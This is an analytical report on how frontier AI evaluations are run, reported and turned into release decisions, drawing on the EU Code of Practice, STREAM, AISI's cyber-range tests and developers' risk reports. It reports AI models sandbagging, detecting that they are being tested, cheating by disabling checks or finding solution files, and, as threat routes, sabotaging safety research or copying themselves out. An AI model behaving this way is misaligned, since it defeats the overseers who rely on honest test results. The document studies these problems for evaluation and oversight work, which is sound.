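PHYBench, a set of physics problems, lacks internal validity on at least one question because its automatic grader marked a correct answer wrong. The question asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight $P$. A model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, which equals the answer key's $\sqrt{6}P/18$, but the grader awarded no marks. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this example from a review in which physicists checked answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks built from public exercises, the reviewers attributed 148 of 152 cases to errors in the benchmark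 or its grader and four to the model. A test for dangerous knowledge with a grader like that would make a model look much safer than it is.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. These exercises have weak external validity, meaning that their results may not hold outside the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded on expert-level exercises 73% of the time. AISI also warned that each exercise tests particular skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. A developer therefore couldn't justify presenting the 73% as the model's chance of taking over a company network.

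The International Network distinguishes this from construct validity, which is whether the test measures the intended ability at all. Multiple-choice questions about viruses measure what a model can recognise, and a model that does well on them could still be useless to someone working in a laboratory.

A test is reproducible if someone else who repeats it gets a consistent result. Two teams got very different results on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3% on 70 of its challenges. Ansari and colleagues could not get the official solutions, so their physicists derived their own. On 56 of the challenges, with the wording unchanged, the same model scored 82.6%. The choice of challenges can't explain most of the gap, because even if all the model's original successes fell among those 56, its first score on them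 would have been only about 40%. Most of the difference must come from how the two teams ran and graded the test. Artificial Analysis does not report its verdicts on individual challenges, so outsiders can't find out where the two gradings differ.

### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems collected from theoretical physicists. On first marking, the best agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, seemed to have got several problems wrong. When the researchers took these problems back to the physicists who had supplied them, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. The agent's answer matched the corrected solution in each of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

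The researchers don't give the number of corrected problems. If there were four, the first marking would have produced a score of 90% instead of 98%, and a confidence interval around the 90% would not have revealed the errors in the answer key. Such errors matter more for stronger models because they make up a larger share of the model's apparent mistakes.

Rechecking can introduce bias because evaluators tend to recheck only the answers they marked wrong. They find correct answers that were marked wrong because of an error in the answer key, but miss wrong answers that were marked correct because they matched a wrong key. This hardly matters in TheoPhysEval, because its answers are numbers that nobody could guess. On a four-option multiple-choice test, however, a model that picks a wrong option at random will match a wrong key one time in three.

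The larger physics audit shows how far one-sided review can move a score. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. But the first score covers 202 questions and the second only 116. The model got the equivalent of about 96 questions right before the audit and about 91 after, so its score rose only because there were fewer questions. Dropping flawed questions is reasonable, but for this benchmark the auditors reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. Flawed questions with at least one attempt marked right therefore stayed in. Readers can work this out only because Ansari and colleagues disclose both the selection rule and the change in question counts.

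A report should state how many answers people rechecked and how they chose them, and the sample should include some that the grader marked correct. Chandra and colleagues disclose that they ran each agent only once per problem set, that two of their prompts did not specify a convention, and that answers could have leaked because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

### Under-elicitation

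Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, fine-tuning or more computing time. Under-elicitation means doing too little of this. A model that completes a task in a test can do it, but a failure shows only that the model didn't complete the task with the prompt, tools and computing time it was given. A developer who concludes that the model lacks the ability has to justify that separately.

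AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the field appears to advance. A report that leaves out this limit is therefore hard to compare with any other. Leaving out the number of attempts causes the same problem. If a model succeeds at a harmful task 5% of the time, and somebody can try 20 times and recognise a success, the chance of at least one success is about 64%. A developer could honestly report either figure, but 5% is more relevant to an employee who asks once and acts on the answer, and 64% to a criminal who can keep trying.

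A model can score low for reasons unrelated to its ability. It may refuse the task, misread the required format or run into a bug in the test software. The International Network warns that the company hosting a model can degrade it by running it with compressed weights or a shorter context window, and recommends checking early results against published scores.

The Code of Practice requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the misuse actors in their own risk scenario could. Elicitation must also match how people are likely to use the model, including the tools they would connect to it. This standard is sensible, but how demanding it is depends on which misuse actors the developer has in mind. A bored teenager will try a few prompts, while a well-funded criminal group might fine-tune the model for months. A low score therefore means little unless the report identifies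 the attacker that the testers were trying to match.

### Models that behave differently in tests

Elicitation assumes that the model is trying to do well. The Code also requires developers to minimise the risk of "model deception during model evaluations", such as sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. To sandbag selectively, a model must be able to tell tests from real use, and there is evidence that models can infer a lot about their surroundings. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in a sealed test environment had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's precautions.

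A model's awareness of being tested undermines the test's external validity, because the cues that gave the test away won't be there in ordinary use. It doesn't prove that the model is holding back. The International Network recommends that evaluators report any case where a model mentions that it may be in a test and discuss how this could affect the result. It adds that a model that doesn't mention the test may still be aware of it. Measuring unstated awareness is still an open research problem, so finding no signs of evaluation awareness doesn't establish that the model was unaware.

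A model may also cheat by searching the web for the answers, finding a solution file left in the test environment, or disabling the check it was supposed to pass. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating raises a score and sandbagging lowers it, so an average can't reveal either. Somebody has to read the transcripts, or scan them with software and then check the results by hand. A useful report would state how many transcripts were examined, how many showed cheating, and whether those runs count as successes, failures or neither.

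### The Code's rules for running and reporting evaluations

Appendix 3 of the Code of Practice covers how signatories run their evaluations, and Measure 7.3 covers what they put in the Model Report for the EU's AI Office. Besides rigour and elicitation, the appendix requires tests of the safety measures themselves, including against deliberate attempts to get around them. If a developer's case for release depends on a filter that blocks requests about weapons, the developer has to test how often the filter fails.

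The testers need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code suggests a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. Testers also need adequate computing power, staff and engineering support, partly to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. They need time to design or adapt the tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days (four weeks) as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. That may be enough to adapt an existing test, but it is too short to build an ambitious one. AISI's latest simulated network took five months to design, build and secure, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

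Access to the model matters as much as time. Under the Code, testers should get the version with the fewest safety measures and, where appropriate, the model's written reasoning and internal activations. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that evaluators who can only send prompts and read answers may miss abilities and weaknesses that they could find by fine-tuning the model or looking inside it. But each extra person with deep access increases the risk that the model leaks, and under the Code, developers should secure the tests accordingly.

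Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or unless they search and fail to find anyone qualified. If they find no one qualified, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Measure 7.3 requires developers to report all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, so a developer may not run ten tests and report only the three reassuring ones. For each evaluation, the Model Report must describe the tasks, how the developer ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model. It must compare the scores with human baselines where these apply, and across model versions and test settings. It must also compare the risks with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited, and describe the access and resources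 that the internal and external testers had.

The most practical item is the requirement to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official who reads them can see whether the tasks resemble the risk, and whether the grader makes sense. But five samples will often miss a less common fault. If the model cheated or refused in 10% of its runs, the chance that five random transcripts include at least one such run is

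$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41.$$

Raising this to 95% would take 29 transcripts. The developer must provide a larger random sample if the AI Office asks for one, and the office should probably ask routinely. Developers must also include transcripts that shaped their understanding of a risk, which helps reveal rare but alarming behaviour that a random sample would miss.

### Annex XI and SB 53

The binding texts are much less specific. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI of the AI Act requires a detailed description of the provider's evaluation strategies, including results, criteria, metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, the provider must also describe its adversarial testing and any adaptations of the model, such as fine-tuning. The annex doesn't mention elicitation, the number of attempts, human baselines, sample transcripts or how much time the testers had.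 The AI Office could reasonably argue that a description without these isn't "detailed", and Article 55 separately requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could still dispute that each item is required.

California's SB 53 leaves nearly everything about testing to the company. A large frontier developer's transparency report must summarise its risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law doesn't specify which tests to run, how thoroughly to elicit the model's capabilities, whether to switch off its safeguards, or how detailed a summary must be. A company could write that it had tested its model for cyber risk, that the model stayed below the company's threshold, and that an outside firm had helped, without saying whether the model had any hacking tools or refused half the tasks. Because companies must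 follow their own frameworks, how thorough their elicitation has to be depends on what those frameworks promise.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary standard for the public reports that companies issue with their models, written in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, though McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending it to areas such as cybersecurity would be fairly simple. It has 28 criteria in six groups, but some criteria are alternatives, so no test has to meet all 28.

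| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat that the test bears on; which results would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability; a sample question and response |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions; their format and scoring method; how the developer wrote and checked the marking criteria |
| – with human graders | Who they were; how they graded; how often they agreed |
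| – with an AI grader | The model used and any changes to it; how it graded; whether anyone compared it with people or other AI graders |
| Elicitation | The exact model version; which safeguards were active and any adjustments for them; the elicitation techniques |
| Performance | Representative statistics, such as the mean and maximum; measures of uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
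| Baseline, if people took the test | Who they were and how the developer recruited them; their scores and how their test differed from the model's; how the developer got their best performance |
| Baseline, if nobody did | Why a human comparison was unsuitable or impractical; another point of comparison, with an explanation |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion and the evidence for it; what would prove it wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance; predictions of near-term performance; the time allowed for interpreting results before deployment; notable disagreements |

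If a developer decides what a score means only after seeing it, they can explain away almost any score. For example, if a model beats graduate students on a virology test, the developer can say it "still falls short of leading experts". This is harder if the developer writes down before the test which results would show a dangerous capability.

The elicitation criteria address a subtler way to mislead readers, which is to publish results only for models with safeguards already switched on. McCaslin and colleagues note that some companies have done this. Such a model scores low because it refuses most dangerous questions, but the score won't hold once somebody gets around the safeguards. Following the standard also reveals harmless changes to a test that can confuse readers. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, into an open-ended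 one. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who compared the result with scores on the original version would have underestimated o3.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could get top marks by fully describing a very poor test, but readers could then see from the report that the test was poor.

The standard and the Code partly complement each other. STREAM calls for uncertainty measures and the number of runs, which Measure 7.3 doesn't expressly list, and the resulting document is public. The Code requires more transcripts and information about the testers' resources, but these go to a regulator.

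### Advice from the international network and Canada

The International Network's July 2026 guide, written for outside evaluators, goes into more detail on record-keeping. It recommends keeping complete logs of the tested model's work and of any AI grader's decisions, together with the model version, the host, the exact test code and all settings. Evaluators should record whether safeguards were on, justify that choice, and describe any attempts to get past them. They should also keep the prompts and settings they tried and rejected, so that others can judge whether the final setup was fair. Much of this is never published, but nobody could investigate a suspicious result a year later without it.

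The guide covers only automatically graded tests. It leaves out red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps people, and most of what is specific to testing agents, although many of the most important safety claims rely on these methods.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to the same AAIMES Network series, recommends reporting details that engineers tend to forget. Evaluators should explain why they ran the test and which users it represents, because a test that simulates ordinary customers reveals little about how a system responds to a criminal who rephrases a request hundreds of times. They should give the age and language of the questions, since some correct answers change (the post's example is the name of Canada's current prime minister). They should also disclose their relationship with the developer. An evaluator that depends on the developer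 for next year's fees or access isn't necessarily biased, but readers need to know this to decide whether they want a second opinion.

### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026, the UK institute published a result that is easy to overstate. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Unlike an earlier network, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

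*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which each model started on a computer with access to the network but no login credentials. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password, and it received no help beyond that goal. The institute's technical report also lists many conditions, each of which affects a different claim.

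| Stated condition | Claim it weakens | Claim it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Anybody with the public version could do this | The model has the ability, which matters if somebody bypasses the safeguards |
| No security staff or AI responders were defending the network | The model could stay hidden and finish an attack on a monitored network | It can succeed while automated endpoint protection is running |
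| A setup error let the models reach protected internal services from the start | The model can break in from outside | It can take over from a foothold, without login credentials |
| Some Windows protections were off, and the software updates predated September 2026 | The model would beat a fully protected, up-to-date network | It can beat many standard defences |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Results would be similar at a typical company | It can attack a network of this kind |
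| The goal was to recover one password hash | The model can steal data or do lasting damage | It can gain the control that an attacker would want first |

The setup error is the most damaging of these. A flaw in the router's configuration let the models fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they never had to compromise the outward-facing machines first. The test can't show whether they could have. Thesis9 reports that the institute will test the two starting points separately in the next version.

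Turning the safeguards off was the right choice for measuring ability, but it weakens a claim about public use. A matching test with the safeguards on is missing. Measure 7.3 would require a signatory to compare the risks with and without safeguards, whereas an outside institute reports what it had the time and access to test.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. If its true success rate on this network were below about 78%, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs would be less than 5%. But all 12 runs took place on one network, so they don't show how the models would do on a different one.

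Other evidence suggests that results vary a lot between targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the same model succeeded on 39% of "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones when tested on real software and hardware. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a hospital's IT manager can't conclude from Zero Energy that the model would defeat every target. The manager can't assume the hospital is safe either, because a real hospital has old equipment and busy staff who click on links, which offer ways in that Zero Energy lacked.

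GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every attempt. This is the least conclusive of the three results because, as the institute acknowledged, more time, a larger budget or different prompting might have changed it. The two successes are likewise a lower bound, since a person steering the model or better supporting software could improve on them. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

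The institute reported enough detail for readers to make small corrections themselves. GPT-6 Astra solved the network in 11 of 12 runs. The institute disclosed that an unrelated fault in the test equipment cut the twelfth short, so a sceptic can count that run as a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, which some press coverage compared with the five months it took to build the network, although building the network is a different task from solving it. The institute also published medians, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

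Despite these limitations, the result is substantial. Without human help, a general-purpose model repeatedly found its way through a network with many standard defences. Models of the previous generation had not managed this under the same conditions.

### Whether full reporting helps attackers or spoils the tests

There are two serious objections to publishing this much detail. A description of how testers got a model to produce dangerous instructions may teach other people to do the same. Test questions published online also tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the answers.

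Most items in the STREAM table carry no such danger. Nobody can build a weapon from the number of questions, the model version, the computing cap or the fact that safeguards were off, and these are among the details readers most need. Where a detail is dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer omit it from the public report, show it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body. The Canadian guidance likewise distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who needs the full details of a weakness to fix it. The objection hardly applies to the Code's five transcripts, because they go to the AI Office.

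The value of an outside reviewer's statement about a safety test depends on how much access the reviewer had. "We reviewed the method and found it sound" could describe three weeks of work or an afternoon reading slides, so the reviewer should disclose what it saw, how much time it had and who paid.

The usual remedy for contaminated tests is to keep some questions private. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the private ones, it has probably trained on the published ones. The AAIMES Network warns that evaluators may have to withhold a large share of the questions, since developers can use published ones to generate thousands of similar questions for training. A newer worry is that detailed public descriptions of a test could help later models recognise it.

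Secrecy also makes a test's mistakes harder to find, as the physics benchmarks illustrate. The official CritPt solutions stayed private, so a team of physicists had to work from scratch to show that the published scores were far too low. Chandra and colleagues released all 50 of their problems, which lets anyone look for mistakes in the questions, but a high score from a model trained after October 2026 will be weaker evidence.

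A reasonable compromise is to release a random sample of the questions with their answers, keep the rest private, and let an outside expert audit the private answer key. Later models may learn the released questions, but the evaluator can exclude those from scoring. For weapons tests, even a small public sample could be too dangerous, so readers have to rely more on the audit.

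## Stating uncertainty in risk estimates and release decisions

A developer can test a model well, report the test in full and still not know whether to release it. If the model completes 38% of a set of hacking tasks, somebody has to estimate how much harm that ability could cause, decide how much is acceptable, and judge how far off both answers might be. The EU's Code of Practice covers these steps in more detail than the other frameworks but leaves most of the hard choices to the developer.

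### From a test score to a risk estimate

Measure 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify. They may use a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, in numbers or in words. The Code's examples include a single word (such as "moderate"), a matrix entry that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

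A risk matrix can give the same label to two risks whose expected losses differ by a factor of a thousand. If one cell covers every risk with a probability of 1% to 10% and damage of €10 million to €1 billion, the expected loss (probability multiplied by damage) ranges from €100,000 at one corner of the cell to €100 million at the opposite corner.

Numerical estimates are hard to make because a test result supplies only one of the numbers. Take a scenario in which criminals use the model to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom. The extra damage per year is roughly

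$$\text{number of attempts} \times \text{increase in success rate} \times \text{damage per success}.$$

A developer might estimate 5 to 50 attempts, an increase of 1 to 10 percentage points, and damage of €2 million to €50 million. The low ends multiply to €100,000 and the high ends to €250 million. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but even a perfect hacking test would narrow only the middle factor. Estimates of the other two have to come from incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews, all of which Measure 3.1 lists as sources.

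### Tiers and the safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, signatories compare the risk with criteria they have set in advance. These are usually "systemic risk tiers", levels defined by what a model can do. Signatories may also use other measures, including risk estimates, to define a tier. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Tiers are compulsory for the four risks the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

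The developer sets the tiers and must justify why its use of them keeps the risk acceptable. That justification matters because a developer could follow every step and still set a tier too high. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has turned the Code into a template for companies' own frameworks. In the November 2025 version, METR (2025) warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

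When developers apply their criteria, they must include a safety margin. The margin must cover possible changes in the model, such as improvements after the assessment, and the chance that safeguards fail or someone gets around them. It must also allow for errors in the assessment itself, for which the Code mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer whose last three assessments were too optimistic should therefore use a wider margin for the next one.

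The Code doesn't give a method for calculating the margin, and the choice of method can decide the outcome. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 50% on a set of hacking tasks, and its model completes 38%. The developer allows 7 points for sampling error, which is about right for a test with 185 tasks. It allows 8 points for attackers who prompt and equip the model better than the testers did, and 5 points for improvements after release.

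Simple addition gives a margin of 20 points and an upper estimate of 58%, so the model is over the limit. If the three allowances are independent errors, the developer can instead add their squares and take the square root, as with the standard errors of two test scores:

$$\sqrt{7^2 + 8^2 + 5^2} = \sqrt{138} \approx 11.7.$$

The upper estimate is now 49.7%, just under the limit.

Taking the square root is defensible when each error is equally likely to go either way and none affects the others. Large errors then seldom coincide, so adding all the errors together exaggerates the risk. Sampling error fits this description, but the other two allowances do not. Attackers who use better tools than the testers will raise the score, as will later improvements to the model, and neither is likely to lower it.

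The two may also be related. If the testers missed a good technique, the developer's own engineers may find it after release, and the score will then rise for both reasons. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the two allowances, the margin becomes

$$\sqrt{138 + 2\rho \times 8 \times 5},$$

which exceeds the available 12 points as soon as $\rho$ is above 0.075. A correlation that weak would be almost impossible to rule out.

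Adding the allowances together is defensible when errors share a cause, when each allowance is a worst case, or when releasing a dangerous model would be much worse than delaying a safe one. It becomes too strict when there are many small allowances, because it assumes that every error reaches its full allowance at the same time. Developers could then shrink each allowance until the total fits within the limit.

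A better method for this example separates the expected rise from the uncertainty about its size. Suppose better elicitation would add 0 to 8 points and later improvement 0 to 5. The midpoints, 4 and 2.5, are the developer's best guesses, so the developer should add them to the estimate, raising it to 44.5%. The remaining errors are 7, 4 and 2.5 points, which combine to about 8.4 points if treated as independent.

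| Method | Total margin | Upper estimate | Within the 50% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the three allowances | 20.0 points | 58.0% | No |
| Combine them as independent errors | 11.7 points | 49.7% | Yes |
| Add the expected rises, then combine the remaining errors | 14.9 points | 52.9% | No |

The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk, so a developer could defend any of the three to the AI Office. The square-root method is the weakest here. The Model Report must include details of the margin, and a useful entry would list each allowance, the evidence for it and the method of combining them. The entry should also state whether the developer chose that method before seeing the 38%.

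None of these calculations covers a safeguard that isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. A developer might allow a few points for users who trick a filter, but that allowance wouldn't cover a whole group of users whose filter was off. To set the margin for safeguards, the developer therefore needs evidence that they are running everywhere it assumes, as well as tests of how well they work.

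### Reasons for proceeding and when they would fail

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to justify that finding in detail. The report must also describe how the signatory made the decision, whether outsiders influenced it, and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the justification would no longer hold.

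A developer could meet this last requirement with very little:

> Our conclusion could change if the model's capabilities or the threat environment changed significantly.

It would be much more useful to write:

> Our conclusion depends on the model completing fewer than 50% of our hacking tasks and on our filter blocking at least 95% of harmful requests in monthly tests. We will reassess the model if either condition no longer holds, if anyone publishes a reliable way around the filter, or if we triple the computing time that users can buy for one task.

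The difference matters because the developer must update its report when one of the listed conditions occurs, and nobody can tell when a condition that depends on the word "significantly" has been met. The second version also gives the developer's staff something to monitor, though a company that wants to avoid updates has a reason to prefer the first.

Many of these conditions concern what customers do with the model. Measure 7.3(1)(b) requires developers to explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. A developer might assume that customers reach the model only through its own servers, where it can filter their requests. That assumption fails if the developer later publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. The developer might also assume that no customer will connect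 the model to software that scans hospital networks for weak points, an assumption that is harder to check.

Measure 1.1 also requires developers to estimate in their frameworks, for each risk with tiers, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must support the estimate with its "underlying assumptions and uncertainties". For example, a developer might put the chance of reaching the next cyber tier at 50% by June and 90% by the following March, assuming that its training budget grows as planned.

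This is one of the most useful duties in the Code, because anyone with the forecast can check it once the date arrives. A developer that repeatedly reaches tiers earlier than it forecast has evidence that it underestimates how quickly its models advance, and it could use that record to help set the safety margin on its next model.

### Models that count as similarly safe

A developer is exempt from some of the Code's duties, including outside evaluation, for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model. Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model's scores on relevant, light-weight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must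 also not know of any other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The condition on scores is risky if the developer treats a statistically insignificant difference as evidence that two models are alike. Suppose the reference model gets 40% on 200 questions and the new one gets 41%. The difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +11 points, so the new model might be much more capable. Fewer questions would widen the interval, making it easier for a careless developer to conclude that the models were alike.

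To address this, the Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for missing information about the reference model. The sensible way to apply it is to make the developer show that the models are similar. The developer would choose the largest increase it could safely ignore, say 3 points, and claim similarity only if the whole interval lay below that. If both models scored 40%, this would take about 2,050 questions with the two scores treated as independent. A paired comparison would take fewer, but light-weight benchmarks are often much smaller than either method requires.

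Small increases can also add up. Appendix 2 does not expressly stop a developer from comparing a third model with the second and a fourth with the third, provided each reference model has had the required assessment. Ten 1-point increases would put the latest model 10 points above the original, though no single comparison would show a large increase. A careful developer would compare each new model with the last one tested by outsiders.

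### Risk tolerance at NIST and conservatism in banking

NIST's AI RMF sets no acceptable level of risk, so subcategory MAP 1.5 calls for organisations to determine and document their own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk they are ready to bear to reach their goals. Where risks are unacceptable, such as when a catastrophe is possible, the framework advises organisations to stop development and deployment until they can manage those risks.

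The NIST AI RMF has no counterpart to the Code's safety margin. A company could set its risk tolerance at "moderate", document a residual risk of "moderate" under MANAGE 1.4, and release the system without recording how wrong the residual risk rating might be.

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for longer, as they use mathematical models to predict outcomes such as how many borrowers will default. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) summarises the approach US regulators took that year. Every model has some uncertainty, and banks could account for it by making "conservative" adjustments to the model's output, giving the output less weight, or using the model only alongside other methods. For example, a bank whose model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default might make a conservative adjustment and set aside enough money for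 3%.

The 2011 guidance warned that the effect of a conservative adjustment inside a complex model may not be obvious, and that caution can become a substitute for improving the model. Both warnings apply to AI safety margins. A developer that always adds 10 points to its scores may feel less need to find out how much ability its tests miss.

On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which has no passage on conservatism as an answer to uncertainty. It still mentions adjusting a model's output, limiting the model's use and supplementing the model with other analysis. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or violations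 of law. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

AI developers could use one idea from the new guidance, its advice that banks assess their models' risks together as well as one by one. Several models may rely on the same data, methods or assumptions and fail at the same time. This is also a reason not to treat the allowances in a safety margin as independent.

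The comparison with banking has a limit, though. Borrowers default every month, so a bank can check its predictions against actual defaults and learn whether 3% was cautious enough. A developer estimating the chance of a catastrophe gets no such feedback in time to use it.

### What developers write when they cannot rule a capability out

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, included a safety margin called a "6x scaling buffer", which meant roughly that tests should give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in training compute away from a dangerous level. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer (Anthropic, 2026). Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

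Anthropic's first policy also committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. Version 3.0, from February 2026, changed this. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

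The policy now relies more on explanation than on fixed limits. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the report must analyse "remaining absolute risk", the same idea as NIST's residual risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk given competitors' models.

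This promise closes an important loophole. Suppose existing models give an attacker a 10% chance of success and a new one would raise it to 10.5%. The new model's developer can truthfully say that it adds only half a percentage point, and every later developer can say the same of its own model, so readers also need to see the existing 10% risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with existing models to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

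The hardest cases arise when tests no longer give a clear answer. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". This is a good disclosure because it shows readers that the evidence had weakened even though the conclusion hadn't changed. Because of this doubt, Anthropic also published a sabotage risk report that its policy did not yet require. But it didn't estimate how likely it was to be wrong about the threshold.

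In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low" for catastrophic risk from automated research. The rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all give the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues could plausibly disagree, and employees may share the same blind spots.

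Anthropic's ratings for risks from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, show how hard it is to track changes in a risk that is described in words. In a pilot report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* used almost the same phrase in February 2026. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous models. Anthropic's later system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 said the company's assessment "remains that risk is low". A reader could not tell from that phrase whether the risk had grown or only the wording had changed.

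Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The change is a useful warning that the risk is rising, but "low" could still mean one chance in twenty or one in ten thousand.

A risk statement can be unclear about its scope as well as about the size of the risk. Three days after Anthropic published the April update, it clarified that some passages concerned only failures like those it had found in Mythos Preview, and "not all future alignment risks". It also corrected its account of a stress test to say that the test had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Readers can see from the changelog that both corrections narrowed the original claims.

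The August report has the most formal argument of the series. It describes eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model corrupting safety research or copying itself out of the company. For each kind of misalignment, it breaks the risk into roughly three factors: how likely the problem is, how much harm it would do, and how likely safeguards are to fail. It rates most factors in words, such as "low" or "somewhat low". The breakdown helps readers find the claim they doubt, but the report doesn't explain how to multiply ratings given in words. If "low" means anything from 1% to 10%, three lows multiply to between one in a million and one in a thousand.

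Much of the argument depends on the claim that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". In other words, a misaligned model would probably leave signs that Anthropic's monitoring would catch. Suppose the chance of serious hidden misalignment was 5% before anyone looked, and nobody finds any. If monitoring would catch it 90% of the time, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.10}{0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.95} \approx 0.5\%.$$

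If monitoring would catch it only 30% of the time, the chance is still about 3.6%. The same clean record supports very different conclusions depending on the detection rate, so readers need that figure most.

OpenAI has handled uncertainty about a model's risk level by assuming the higher level. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each type of dangerous capability, High and Critical, with stronger safeguards at each. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

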